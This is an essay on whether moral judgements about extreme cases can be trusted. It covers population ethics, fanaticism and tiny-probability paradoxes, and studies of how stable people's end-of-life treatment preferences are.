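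Stoner and Swartwood propose three tests for a philosophical example, none of which mentions realism:

- Most of the intended audience can form a definite belief about it.
- They would still stand by this belief after some reflection.
- The belief really does conflict with the view that the example is supposed to challenge.

In one of their examples, an alien with seven feet and a snout lands on Earth and asks the way to the nearest library so that it can learn about human culture. The case is absurd, but it is easy to judge that killing and eating the alien to see if it tastes good would be impermissible. By contrast, they could not reach any verdict on a story by Parfit that involves collapsing wreckage, a threatened child and a stranger's two legs, because it is too complicated and leaves out facts that seem relevant.

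The alien case shows a gap in the familiarity argument. Nobody has met such a creature, but everyone is familiar with what matters in the case, which is that someone curious and harmless would die for a trivial reason. People's experience can therefore help them judge even a very strange case. The case of willing slaves is harder to judge because their wish to be slaves is both what makes it strange and what matters morally.

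The three tests give a mixed result for torture and dust specks. Many of the Less Wrong readers were unsure, so for them the case fails the test of definite belief. Those who choose the specks do hold a belief that conflicts with adding up harms. Whether they should keep it depends partly on whether Broome is right about large numbers. This makes his doubt one reason among others to be less confident in a particular judgement, and people can weigh it case by case.

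An example that passes all three tests can still mislead someone who generalises from it. Shelly Kagan criticised philosophers for assuming that if a factor makes a difference in one case, it makes a difference in every case. Jonathan Dancy had similar doubts about analogies from imagined cases to real ones. This is a serious problem for extreme cases, because a group of a trillion people may differ from a group of a thousand in more than size.

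### The Repugnant Conclusion under three policies

Huemer illustrates the Repugnant Conclusion with numbers small enough to make the stakes clear. A welfare level of zero means a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The table shows his worlds A and Z and adds a third, V, in which some people are in torment.

| World | Inhabitants | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
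| Z | 100 million people at 3 | 300 million |
| V | 400 million people at 3 and 10 million at −100 | 200 million |

Someone who trusts her judgement will say that A is better than Z. Huemer derives the opposite from three principles that most people find hard to deny, so she has to reject at least one of them. She must also explain why the number of people sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. A hundred million lives at welfare level 99 would presumably be better than a million at 100, so somewhere between 99 and 3, extra people must stop making up for lower welfare.

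Huemer lists five signs that an intuition needs revising, and thinks the aversion to Z has them all. It conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, biases could explain it, several independent arguments count against it, it has little support from other intuitions or from theory, and the contrary view has a natural explanation. The biases he suspects include our inability to imagine large numbers and our tendency to ask which world we would prefer to live in, which favours A but ignores everyone who exists only in Z.

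Using smaller numbers helps to separate these biases. A thousand people at welfare level 3 still have three times the total welfare of ten people at level 100, and most people have a fair grasp of numbers up to about a thousand. If someone still prefers the ten excellent lives, large numbers can't explain her preference, though she may be imagining herself as one of the ten. So for her, Broome's doubt gives little reason to discount the judgement about A and Z, and Huemer has to rely more on his other arguments.

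Someone who trusts the principle of total welfare will prefer Z to A. She must also prefer V to A because, on that principle, the slight happiness of 400 million people outweighs the agony of ten million. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Many people find it even harder to accept than the original Repugnant Conclusion, so the principle also conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions, which is the first of Huemer's five signs.

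The third policy is to suspend both the judgement and the principle. A person who does this has no view on whether A or Z is better, but she can still say that Z would be better with everyone at 4 and that V would be better without the torment, since those changes make some people better off and nobody worse off. However, she gives up the axiom of completeness, and her policy won't help her if she has to choose between A and Z. She may also need to suspend judgement about the ten and the thousand, a choice that a village could face. For someone who will never have to make such choices, this is the easiest policy to defend.

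### Getting off the train to crazy town

Anyone who wants to keep a principle for ordinary cases without following it everywhere has to decide where to stop. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at a charitable funder, compared moral argument to a train to "crazy town", a popular image quoted in the post *When to get off the train to crazy town*. Some passengers get off before the point where they would care only about preventing human extinction. Others stay on, and there may be stranger stops further along.

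In *Getting on a different train*, a forum post about the train to crazy town, Peter McLaughlin doubts that anyone can get off, and argues that the later stops need no new premises. Someone who weighs everybody's welfare impartially has already accepted the premises that lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Another stop is pressing a button that has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each press raises the expected total by 2%, so someone who maximises expected value keeps pressing. After ten presses the expected total is about 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

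McLaughlin takes a general form of the problem from a 1996 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose option A is better than option B in every way except welfare, and we keep adding welfare to B. Either B eventually becomes better whatever else is wrong with it, or additional welfare counts for less and less, so that no amount makes B better. Anna's values lead to the first result and Ben's to the second. According to Cowen, every theory that can rank all options and gives welfare some weight leads to one of these results.

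Cowen suggests that we stop trying to rank all options. He told the philosopher William MacAskill that utilitarianism may be "only a mid-scale theory", useful for judging rent control or tariffs but not for deciding how to live or what to do about infinite populations. MacAskill answered that we should be more ambitious. McLaughlin is a little over 60% confident in something like Cowen's position. He thinks B may reach a point, as it gains welfare, where nobody can compare it with A.

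The obvious objection is that any stopping point is arbitrary. McLaughlin borrows a reply from Bernard Williams, who held that we can have a principled reason to draw a line somewhere without having one to draw it in any particular place. There is good reason to set a voting age, for example, but nineteen would work nearly as well as eighteen. When the stakes are large, though, the line's position can matter a great deal. Raising Ben's ceiling from 10^11 to 10^12 made him give up the certain rescue for the gamble.

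One commenter under McLaughlin's post described three options: do without principles, go to crazy town, or use principles and abandon them when their implications get too crazy. The third option relies on the judgements that Broome and Greene distrust, because someone who abandons a principle when its implications look too crazy is trusting her judgement about an extreme case. To avoid this, she would have to decide beforehand where to stop applying the principle, based on where her evidence for it runs out, much as an engineer gives a crane a maximum load.

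She can leave a population size out of her utility function only if she is certain that it will never occur. If she thinks there is any chance of 3^^^3 happy people, the mugger can name that number, and she needs to know how much she values that many happy people before she can calculate the expected utility of paying him. She also cannot leave out a trillion people, since there may be that many one day.

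### When judgements have authority

In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram (2014) objects to the common assumption that reflective equilibrium works for almost any philosophical problem. He thinks we should use it only in subjects where we have reason to expect it to work, and his clearest example is grammar. A language is a tool for communication, and it would be useless if its speakers were usually wrong about how to use it. Linguists can therefore treat speakers' judgements as mostly right while they look for rules that fit those judgements.

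According to Millgram, Rawls had a reason to fit political theory to people's intuitions, because institutions are stable only if they seem reasonable to the people who live under them. Physicists have no such reason, and those who formulated quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, did not try to make it fit anyone's intuitions. Millgram thinks philosophers have failed to apply reflective equilibrium successfully to moral theory.

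His limits concern subject matter rather than size, but his question is also useful for extreme cases. We have a reason to take people's judgements about promises and theft seriously, because rules about these things have to make sense to the people who live by them. No one lives by a ranking of populations of 10^20 and 10^40, so that reason doesn't apply there. If there are moral facts about such populations, our intuitions may be no better a guide to them than to quantum electrodynamics. But if the question is what a particular person cares about, as it was for Armstrong's critic, her judgements have some of the authority of a native speaker's judgements about her own language.

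Even native speakers can be wrong about difficult cases. Most English speakers reject the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it, although it follows the same rule as "The rat the cat bit died". Linguists usually keep the rule and attribute the rejection to limited memory, and they can support this by letting people work through the sentence slowly. People who distrust judgements about large numbers need similar evidence that these judgements change when people get help understanding the cases. The experiments on population ethics only partly provide it. Reflection moved Caviola and colleagues' participants towards favouring the population with higher total welfare, but Schönegger and Grodeck's participants more often gave up their principles than their judgements about cases.

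## Why no rule for extreme stakes keeps every conviction

Most people hold several beliefs about gambles with a very small chance of a very large good that can't all be true. Learning more or thinking longer can settle some conflicts in people's values, but part of this conflict is logical, so anyone who holds all of these beliefs has to give one up.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas show this with a deathbed story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

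| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | just under one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worth taking. It seems much too cautious to turn down ten times as many years because the chance of getting them is a thousandth lower. But someone who takes all 50,000 trades has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. That leaves three ways out:

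- At some point a trade is not worth taking, however large the new prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
- The long shot really is better than the sure year, and the same goes for any sure good and any chance above zero, if the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. It is nearly the same as fanaticism, the more common name.
- "Better than" is not transitive.

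The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers, or on years of life. The devil could offer lives saved instead, and he could multiply the prize by a googol each time if a factor of ten seemed too small.

Both mistakes are familiar on a smaller scale. Francis's *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, gives the examples of someone who runs out of toilet paper because he won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to celebrate a lottery win he hasn't had yet. Most people avoid both mistakes without a general rule. The devil's offers connect the two kinds of case by a chain of small steps, and a general rule has to settle every step.

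The chain resembles the one that led from torture to slightly hot baths. Some people rejected that chain by saying that agony differs in kind from discomfort. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this reply is harder to make about probability, which has no natural boundary between high and low.

### The price of a ceiling

A ceiling on utility gives a natural reason to stop trading. Suppose Ben, whose utility levels off at a billion, applies his formula to years of his own life. He makes ten trades and refuses the eleventh. This seems very sensible, because by then he has a 99% chance of ten billion happy years, which is already worth almost as much to him as any number of years could be.

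But the same ceiling leads to odd choices elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas consider two bets on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first bet gives ten billion years of happy life and the second gives 10^80 years. If it lands tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. Someone for whom ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling will choose the first bet, to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. Ben's formula would lead him to the same choice once the smaller prize reached about 40 billion years, if he counted a second of misery as being as bad as a second of happiness is good.

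A ceiling can also make a choice depend on distant events that nobody can influence. In the following case, adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, Ben can create happy lives here, while luck alone determines how many happy lives exist in a distant galaxy.

| | 98.9% chance | 0.1% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy, whatever Ben does | 10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that option 1 adds here | any number, however large | 0 | 0 |
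| Lives that option 2 adds here | 0 | 10 billion | 0 |

Option 1 can create far more lives and is 989 times as likely to create any. Yet Ben chooses option 2 because, when he counts both places together, it gives a 99% chance of at least ten billion lives, while option 1 gives only a 98.9% chance of more. He is refusing one of the devil's trades, but here the refusal looks much less sensible, because nothing he does affects the distant galaxy.

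Ceilings don't even rule out long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude the theory that someone faked the records of its happy past. Suppose the records describe 30 billion good lives, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are false and the past contained nothing of value. Ben can choose an option that saves a billion people if the records are true or one that saves 10,000 people if they are false. If the records are true, the world is so close to his ceiling that saving a billion people adds only about 0.00006 to his expected utility. The second option adds 0.01 despite its one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone, so he chooses it.

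Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds another problem for people who hold an additive view of value, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of how well everyone's life goes. If they also put a ceiling on utility, they will sometimes have to recommend a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

For example, suppose three billion people could either each have one extra happy year for certain or share the outcome of a single draw, with a 90% chance that each gets three extra years and a 10% chance that nobody gets any. The draw gives each person an average of 2.7 extra years, so even someone quite cautious might prefer it. But Ben, with a ceiling of a billion, values the three billion sure years at about 950 million and the draw at about 900 million. He therefore chooses the sure years, although they are a worse prospect for every person.

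Ben could answer that a disaster which strikes everyone at once deserves more caution than three billion separate risks. That belief is reasonable, but he then has to explain who benefits from his caution, since each person he is protecting would have better prospects without it.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows a different kind of risk aversion, in which a person gives good but unlikely outcomes less weight than their probabilities. As Beckstead and Thomas note, this still leads to fanaticism if utility has no upper limit. A cautious person might square each chance, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion, but the devil can make up for this by offering a prize a million times as large.

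### The price of ignoring small chances

Another way to refuse the devil is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and several philosophers have recently defended versions of it.

Suppose a woman ignores every chance below one in a million and otherwise maximises expected years of life. She accepts 13,808 trades and refuses the next, which would take her below the limit. By then her ticket has barely more than one chance in a million of working, so she has given up the sure year and will almost certainly die that night. A higher limit would stop her earlier, but it would also make her ignore dangers that sensible people guard against.

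The rule also depends on how she divides up the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a one-half chance of ten happy years. If she counts "ten happy years" as one outcome, its probability is far above any reasonable limit, and she accepts the offer. But the ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If she lists these separately, she ignores every one and concludes that the same offer is worthless.

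A more careful version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, avoids this problem. Under it, she ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at each end, up to some small total probability. She then compares expected values over the rest, and uses the extremes only to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely no longer makes a difference, because she still sets aside the same range of probability at each end.

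Tail discounting still gives strange results near the limit. If one option's chance of creating 10^80 lives is a trillionth of a percent below the limit, and another option's chance of creating a single life is just above it, someone who uses tail discounting can't prefer the first. Kosonen adds that people who discount small probabilities violate the independence axiom, so someone can exploit them with a sequence of deals that ends in a certain loss, unless they have some way of planning around it.

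Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks these rules ignore the wrong things. He compares two offers for his pocket change. A shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. A warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if both had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits everything he believes about the weather, while the magic would force him to abandon his understanding of how the world works.

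He therefore proposes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, those that could occur only if some theory they barely believe were true. This proposal explains our reaction to the mugger better than a limit on probability does. It also defeats the mugger's main tactic of promising more and more, because a large enough promise could be kept only by magic.

But "barely believe" is itself a matter of probability. Kaczmarek concedes this because he had to deal with a case in which a device built in a garage would destroy the world if one of two rival theories of physics were true. Someone torn between the theories can't ignore the danger just because the other theory would make it outlandish. So his rule also needs a limit on how much someone must believe a theory before she takes its consequences seriously. The rule also doesn't settle what to do about a vast prize that ordinary physics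 allows. Kaczmarek offers it to defend fanatics against muggers, not to replace fanaticism.

### The price of taking every long shot

Someone with unbounded utility can accept all the devil's trades and say that the last ticket is worth more than the first. She first runs into trouble with the gamble that Armstrong's first critic described, a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which Bernoulli also introduced. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n units of utility if this takes *n* flips. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

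Adding one unit to every prize obviously makes the gamble better, but its expected utility is still infinite, so comparing expected utilities doesn't show which version to choose. Suppose instead that the player wins 2^n when the number of flips, n, is odd and loses 2^n when it is even. The sum is then 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0, so this gamble has no expected utility.

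Every prize in the original St Petersburg gamble is finite, but the gamble's expected value is infinite, so whatever the player wins is worth less to her than the gamble was. Suppose she can choose between two separate St Petersburg gambles. However the second turns out, she would rather have the first, unplayed, than her winnings. Yet before either is played, the two are equally good. This violates the principle, which seems hard to deny, that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

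Beckstead and Thomas prove that the difficulty doesn't come from expected utility. Anyone who accepts fanaticism can build such a gamble as follows:

1. Choose any good prize. By fanaticism, some second prize is so good that a one-half chance of it is better than the first prize for certain.
2. Some third prize is so good that a one-quarter chance of it is better than the second prize for certain. Continue in this way, halving the chance each time.
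3. Combine these chances in one gamble, with a one-half chance of the second prize, a one-quarter chance of the third, and so on.
4. The whole gamble is at least as good as any one of its chances taken alone, and each of those is better than the previous prize for certain. So the gamble is better than every prize it could pay.

A fanatic has to give up either the principle about what a prospect could lead to or the assumption in the last step that extra chances of winning can't make a gamble worse.

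Fanaticism also leads to an obsession with infinite goods. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than a sure good, then the same chance of an infinite prize must be better as well. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that nobody can ever achieve an infinite good. They could build a utopia with their resources, but if they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything searching for an infinite good, and they will never become certain enough to stop.

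People pursuing either aim might act in much the same way for now. A civilisation that survives and flourishes does well by finite standards and also has the best chance of finding an infinite good, if there is one. But the fanatic would have strange reasons for ordinary decisions. Her main reason not to smoke would be that she might live long enough for someone to discover how to give her infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly count.

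Kosonen's thesis opens with a dialogue that challenges the most popular practical defence of maximising expected utility, which is that people who do so fare best in the long run. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings bliss on a vast number of planets, and tails brings fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years, up to 20 million times, but the chance that the coin ever lands heads is much smaller than one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because he calculates that the expected value is excellent. People who follow his policy will almost certainly suffer for a billion years, so in this case the long-run results are a reason not to maximise expected utility.

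### Planning ahead for muggers

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) examines whether a fanatic could protect herself by being more modest about her own estimates. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 10^−16 from one of 10^−19, and the difference can decide whether the mugger's offer is worth accepting. In the paper's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal has lost his wallet, and his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is looking for people like him. The muggers ask each victim how likely they are to be honest, then promise just enough to make the deal worthwhile by his estimate.

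Arnauld begins with a simple model. Half the muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his impression of a mugger is no better than a guess, and the chance that any given mugger is honest is about 5 × 10^−17. Pascal's wallet is worth one util, and each mugger offers him what seems to be a 50% profit on it.

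If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 happy days, which is really worth about 0.75 utils, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth about 7,500 utils, so Pascal should plan to accept. He ends up paying only the muggers who seem less honest.

Pascal objects that if his impressions are no evidence at all, he should ignore them. Arnauld agrees, but says that real impressions are some evidence, and Pascal may misjudge how much. Arnauld also gives a reason to expect overestimates, even if Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the true figure is 10^−15, the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the true figure. So people who estimate tiny probabilities should often scale down the results. Russell thinks this matters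 for donors choosing between bed nets that certainly help and speculative projects that might help far more people.

Still, any reduction of this kind is finite, and a mugger can overcome it by promising more. Pascal's precautions change which offers he should accept but don't free him from fanaticism. Better planning helps with the part of his trouble that came from bad estimates, but the rest would remain even for someone who never made a mistake about probabilities.

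### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that despite these problems, the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. People who reject fanaticism must turn down trades as attractive as the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently, or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their rankings will depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

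Wilkinson's last charge bears directly on reflection, because those who reject fanaticism will often rank gambles differently from how they already know they would if they learned more. Someone might know that she would prefer the sure good to the long shot whatever she found out about ancient Egypt, yet have to prefer the long shot until she finds out. It's odd to act on a preference when you know that learning more would reverse it.

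The argument from remote events relies on a principle called separability. If one prospect is better than another, it is still better when we add the same distant events to both, whatever those events may be. This is the principle that Ben violated when he let a distant galaxy affect his choice. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, proves that separability can't be true in general if the number of happy lives is all that matters. His proof uses three lotteries:

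- In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and 2^n people get happy lives if this takes *n* flips.
- In lottery X, someone flips an extra coin. Heads gives one happy life. Tails gives twice the number in W, minus one.
- Lottery Y is the same as X, with heads and tails reversed on the extra coin.

Lottery W gives 2, 4 or 8 lives with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each give 1, 3 or 7 lives with the same chances, and so on, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin flip decides which of X and Y gives one life, and the other gives one less than twice the number in W. Together, X and Y always give exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, so the two copies can't be better.

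Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. A restricted version of separability still supports it, given some stronger assumptions, and he finds all the consistent views very strange. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the premises of such an argument can survive these objections. But the restriction needs a good justification of its own. Separability was convincing because distant lives seem irrelevant to a choice made here, and they seem just as irrelevant when their number depends on a St Petersburg gamble.

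Uncertainty about values also supports fanaticism. Suppose a woman is 99.9% sure that Ben's values are right and gives Anna's, which have no ceiling, a 0.1% chance. She judges each option by averaging the value Ben and Anna would give it, weighted by those probabilities. She can save 100,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving more. If the larger number is 10^12, she values the gamble at about 2,000 lives and refuses it. If it is 10^15, she values the gamble at about a million lives and accepts, although she is almost certain that Ben would be right to refuse.

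Beckstead and Thomas derive the general result from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a person uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about both facts and values, and shares every preference that all the theories she takes seriously have in common, then any confidence at all in a fanatical theory makes her own preferences fanatical. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most likely, as some philosophers recommend. But then a theory she thinks is 49% likely may have no influence on what she does.

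### Why the opposite rule fails too

A person can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism, which Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, defines as the view that rationality requires people to refuse some long shots, however large the prize. Anti-fanaticism has initial intuitive support, because most of us would refuse to exchange a long and happy life for a gamble that offers a one-in-a-googol chance of a better life and otherwise instant death.

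Tarsney observes that real choices seldom look like this. Without her vote, a voter's candidate already has some reasonable chance of winning, perhaps 50%, and her vote raises it very slightly. Likewise, when someone spends money on preventing human extinction, only the difference she makes to the risk is tiny, not the risk itself. Tail discounting doesn't help here. If she can reduce the risk of extinction from 50% to very slightly less, she ignores the most extreme outcomes whether or not she acts, and the comparison comes out as before.

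A full anti-fanatic must therefore say that some sure improvement is always worth more than a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better that outcome is. Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences. As an illustration, suppose the improvement is one extra happy day and the small shift is one in a thousand. Someone will draw one of 1,000 tickets, and the table shows how many happy days each would give.

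| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| After 1 trade | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| After 2 trades | 2 | 2 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| After 999 trades | 999 | 999 | 999 | 2,000 |
| After 1,000 trades | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each trade takes 1,000 days from one ticket and adds a day to all the others. The anti-fanatic accepts each trade because a nearly certain extra day outweighs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a large loss. After 1,000 trades, she is certain to get 1,000 days, one fewer than she was certain to get at the start. She prefers each position to the one before it, but she also prefers the first position to the last.

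Besides anti-fanaticism, the proof assumes only that any outcome could be at least slightly better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences should not go in a circle. The last assumption is weaker than transitivity, and Tarsney thinks it is the only one that anyone could plausibly deny. Denying it might do little harm in practice, because someone who ignores only shifts in probability smaller than 10^−15 would have to make at least 10^15 trades to complete the circle.

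Ceilings on utility avoid the circle because they don't fully satisfy anti-fanaticism. If humanity is likely to survive and have a very good future, the value of Ben's world is probably already close to his ceiling. He may then prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain, since one more life would add almost nothing to that value.

Tarsney recommends a middle position that gives up completeness, so a person may have no preference between some long shots and some sure goods. She begins with no view about most of the tickets. Each time she accepts a trade, she commits to ranking what she gets at least as high as what she gives up. After 999 trades, these commitments prevent her from making the last trade.

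This option is the most attractive for someone who really has no values about extreme cases, since it doesn't require her to invent any. But it protects her less than it seems to. She began with 1,001 days for certain, and when she stops she has a 99.9% chance of 999. She has avoided a sure loss of one day but has almost certainly lost two. Tarsney grants that taking trades this far might be unreasonable, though he thinks it isn't obviously irrational.

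Someone who gives up transitivity can keep both of her reactions to the devil's trades, that each one is good and that making them all is terrible. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this view, but they think it reasonable to become more confident in it, because their arguments create new problems for the other two views and none for this one. But giving up transitivity would not help a dying person choose from all 50,001 tickets at once. Whichever ticket she picked, another would be better, because each ticket is worse than the next and the last is worse than the first.

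### Which conviction people would drop

These proofs support Armstrong's claim that values are tentative in extreme cases, for people whose firm convictions about long odds conflict. Even a perfect understanding of the cases wouldn't remove this disequilibrium, because the convictions would still conflict. But the proofs don't apply to everyone. Someone who has always thought that ten billion happy years are as good as anyone could want may refuse the devil's eleventh trade without regret, and accept the odd consequences when they are pointed out.

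A proof also cannot determine which conviction she would drop. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, Tarsney prefers to leave some options unranked, and Beckstead and Thomas remain undecided, although they know much the same theorems. Other people might choose by temperament or by which example they heard first.

The proofs also complicate Armstrong's bet that people who fix their values in advance will want to revise them. If no rule keeps every conviction, someone who holds them all will dislike some verdicts of any utility function she chooses. Disliking one verdict is therefore weak evidence that she chose badly, because she would have disliked some verdicts of any other function too.

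## What people value after living through what they had only imagined

Armstrong's wager under *Anti-Pascaline agent* was that people who fix their values for extreme cases would find life in the worlds they had described very different from what they expected, and would want to change their values. Nobody can test this on a population of 10^20, but people do sometimes decide what they would want in a state they have never been in, and then enter it. Many make such decisions in an advance directive, a document in which they state which medical treatments they want given or withheld if they become too ill to decide.

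Suppose a healthy woman writes that she would refuse a ventilator because she expects to be miserable on one. She later falls ill, spends months on one and finds that she enjoys most days. Her forecast was wrong. If she now wants to stay on the ventilator, her preference has changed too, but she may still care about the same thing as before, whether she is miserable. Her moral values have changed only if she now has a different view of what makes a life worth living or how people should treat one another. For example, she may have believed that depending on others robs a life of its dignity, and no longer believe it.

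Researchers have measured forecasts and preferences much more often than moral values, so most of the evidence bears on only part of what Armstrong predicted.

### Wishes written down before an illness

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people more than once about treatment near death. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to go without a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to have one. Nine of the studies looked at changes in health, which should matter most if people learn from being ill, but the review found no consistent link between these changes and changes in preferences.

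Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a later review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They covered 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of these studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues concluded that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, and rely less on wishes recorded long before.

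Much of this disagreement may come from how the reviewers counted. Auriemma and colleagues looked at the share of people, or of separate preferences, that stayed the same. Murali and colleagues counted every patient who had changed at least once, and used the highest figure if a study gave several. By their definition, researchers who ask more often will find more change. If each patient has a 10% chance of changing their previous answer at each new interview, 10% of patients will count as having changed after two interviews and 47% after seven, although their answers are equally steady in both cases. Murali and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 15 studies they rated as good, where each additional interview was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

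Results also depend on whether researchers compare people's answers over time or ask them whether their views have changed. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed 5,726 Dutch people with advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, those who had experienced a life event, such as a change in their health or the death of a loved one, said whether it had changed their views about the end of life. They had to rely on their memory of their earlier views.

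People's memories of their earlier preferences are unreliable. In a study by psychologists Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus, 401 people over 65 said whether they would accept treatments such as tube feeding if a serious illness made them necessary. A year later, about a third had changed their minds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*, and most of these people (75%, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop) didn't think they had. The people who would make decisions for them if they became incapable were even less aware of the changes, with false memories in 86% of cases.

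Two other studies followed people in very different states of health. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu used a large American survey in which older people reported whether their living wills asked doctors to limit treatment (*Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, 2021). Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues interviewed patients whose doctors expected them to live six months or less (*The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*).

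| Study | People | How researchers measured change | Share whose wishes stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Wijmen and colleagues | Dutch owners of directives who had been through a life event in the past 18 months | Asked them whether their views had changed | 97–98% (including those whose views became stronger) |
| Lou and colleagues | 5,646 older Americans, over eight years | Compared their reports about their living wills | 88% |
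| Jabbarian and colleagues | 104 patients with advanced cancer | Compared their answers | 81% after one month, 68% over the whole follow-up |
| Ditto and Loftus, in the Los Angeles Times | 401 people over 65, over one year | Compared their answers | About 67% |

In all four studies, most people's wishes stayed the same. The Dutch study probably overstates this stability, since people may have forgotten what they used to think. Only about 1.5% of the right-to-die association members in that study said their views had changed. If they overlooked three out of four changes, as the people in Ditto and Loftus's study did, the true figure would be about 6%. In each 18-month period, 6–10% altered a directive or wrote a new one, which also suggests more change than they reported. However, some may only have wanted to express the same wishes more clearly.

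The Dutch respondents were also unusual. Only about 7% of people in the Netherlands have an advance directive, and those who join an association to get one have probably thought about death more than most. Many of their life events, such as the birth of a grandchild, were far from extreme.

Sometimes a person who seems to have changed her mind had no settled view before. *Longitudinal Health-Related Values Discussions for Patients Undergoing Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant* describes a patient who declined to discuss these questions before a stem-cell transplant and again about two weeks after it. By day 30, the patient wanted resuscitation and a ventilator, and hoped to stay alive until a higher power intervened. The patient may have had no preference earlier, or may have kept one private. Most of the other patients wanted much the same things a year after the transplant as before it.

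### What changes when people fall ill

Auriemma and colleagues found that sick people generally changed their wishes less than healthy people did, although we might expect the opposite if people revised their wishes because they had learned what illness was like. However, many of the patients were already seriously ill when researchers first interviewed them, so they could have done most of their revising by then. To test Armstrong's prediction properly, researchers would have to interview people while they were healthy and again once they were ill. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of 39 studies, found few that compared people before and after an event, and most of the participants were white and living at home in North America or Europe.

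Researchers can't interview people again once they are in some of the states that worry people most. For example, a man who writes that he would not want to live in a permanent coma can't tell anyone what he thinks of it once he is in one.

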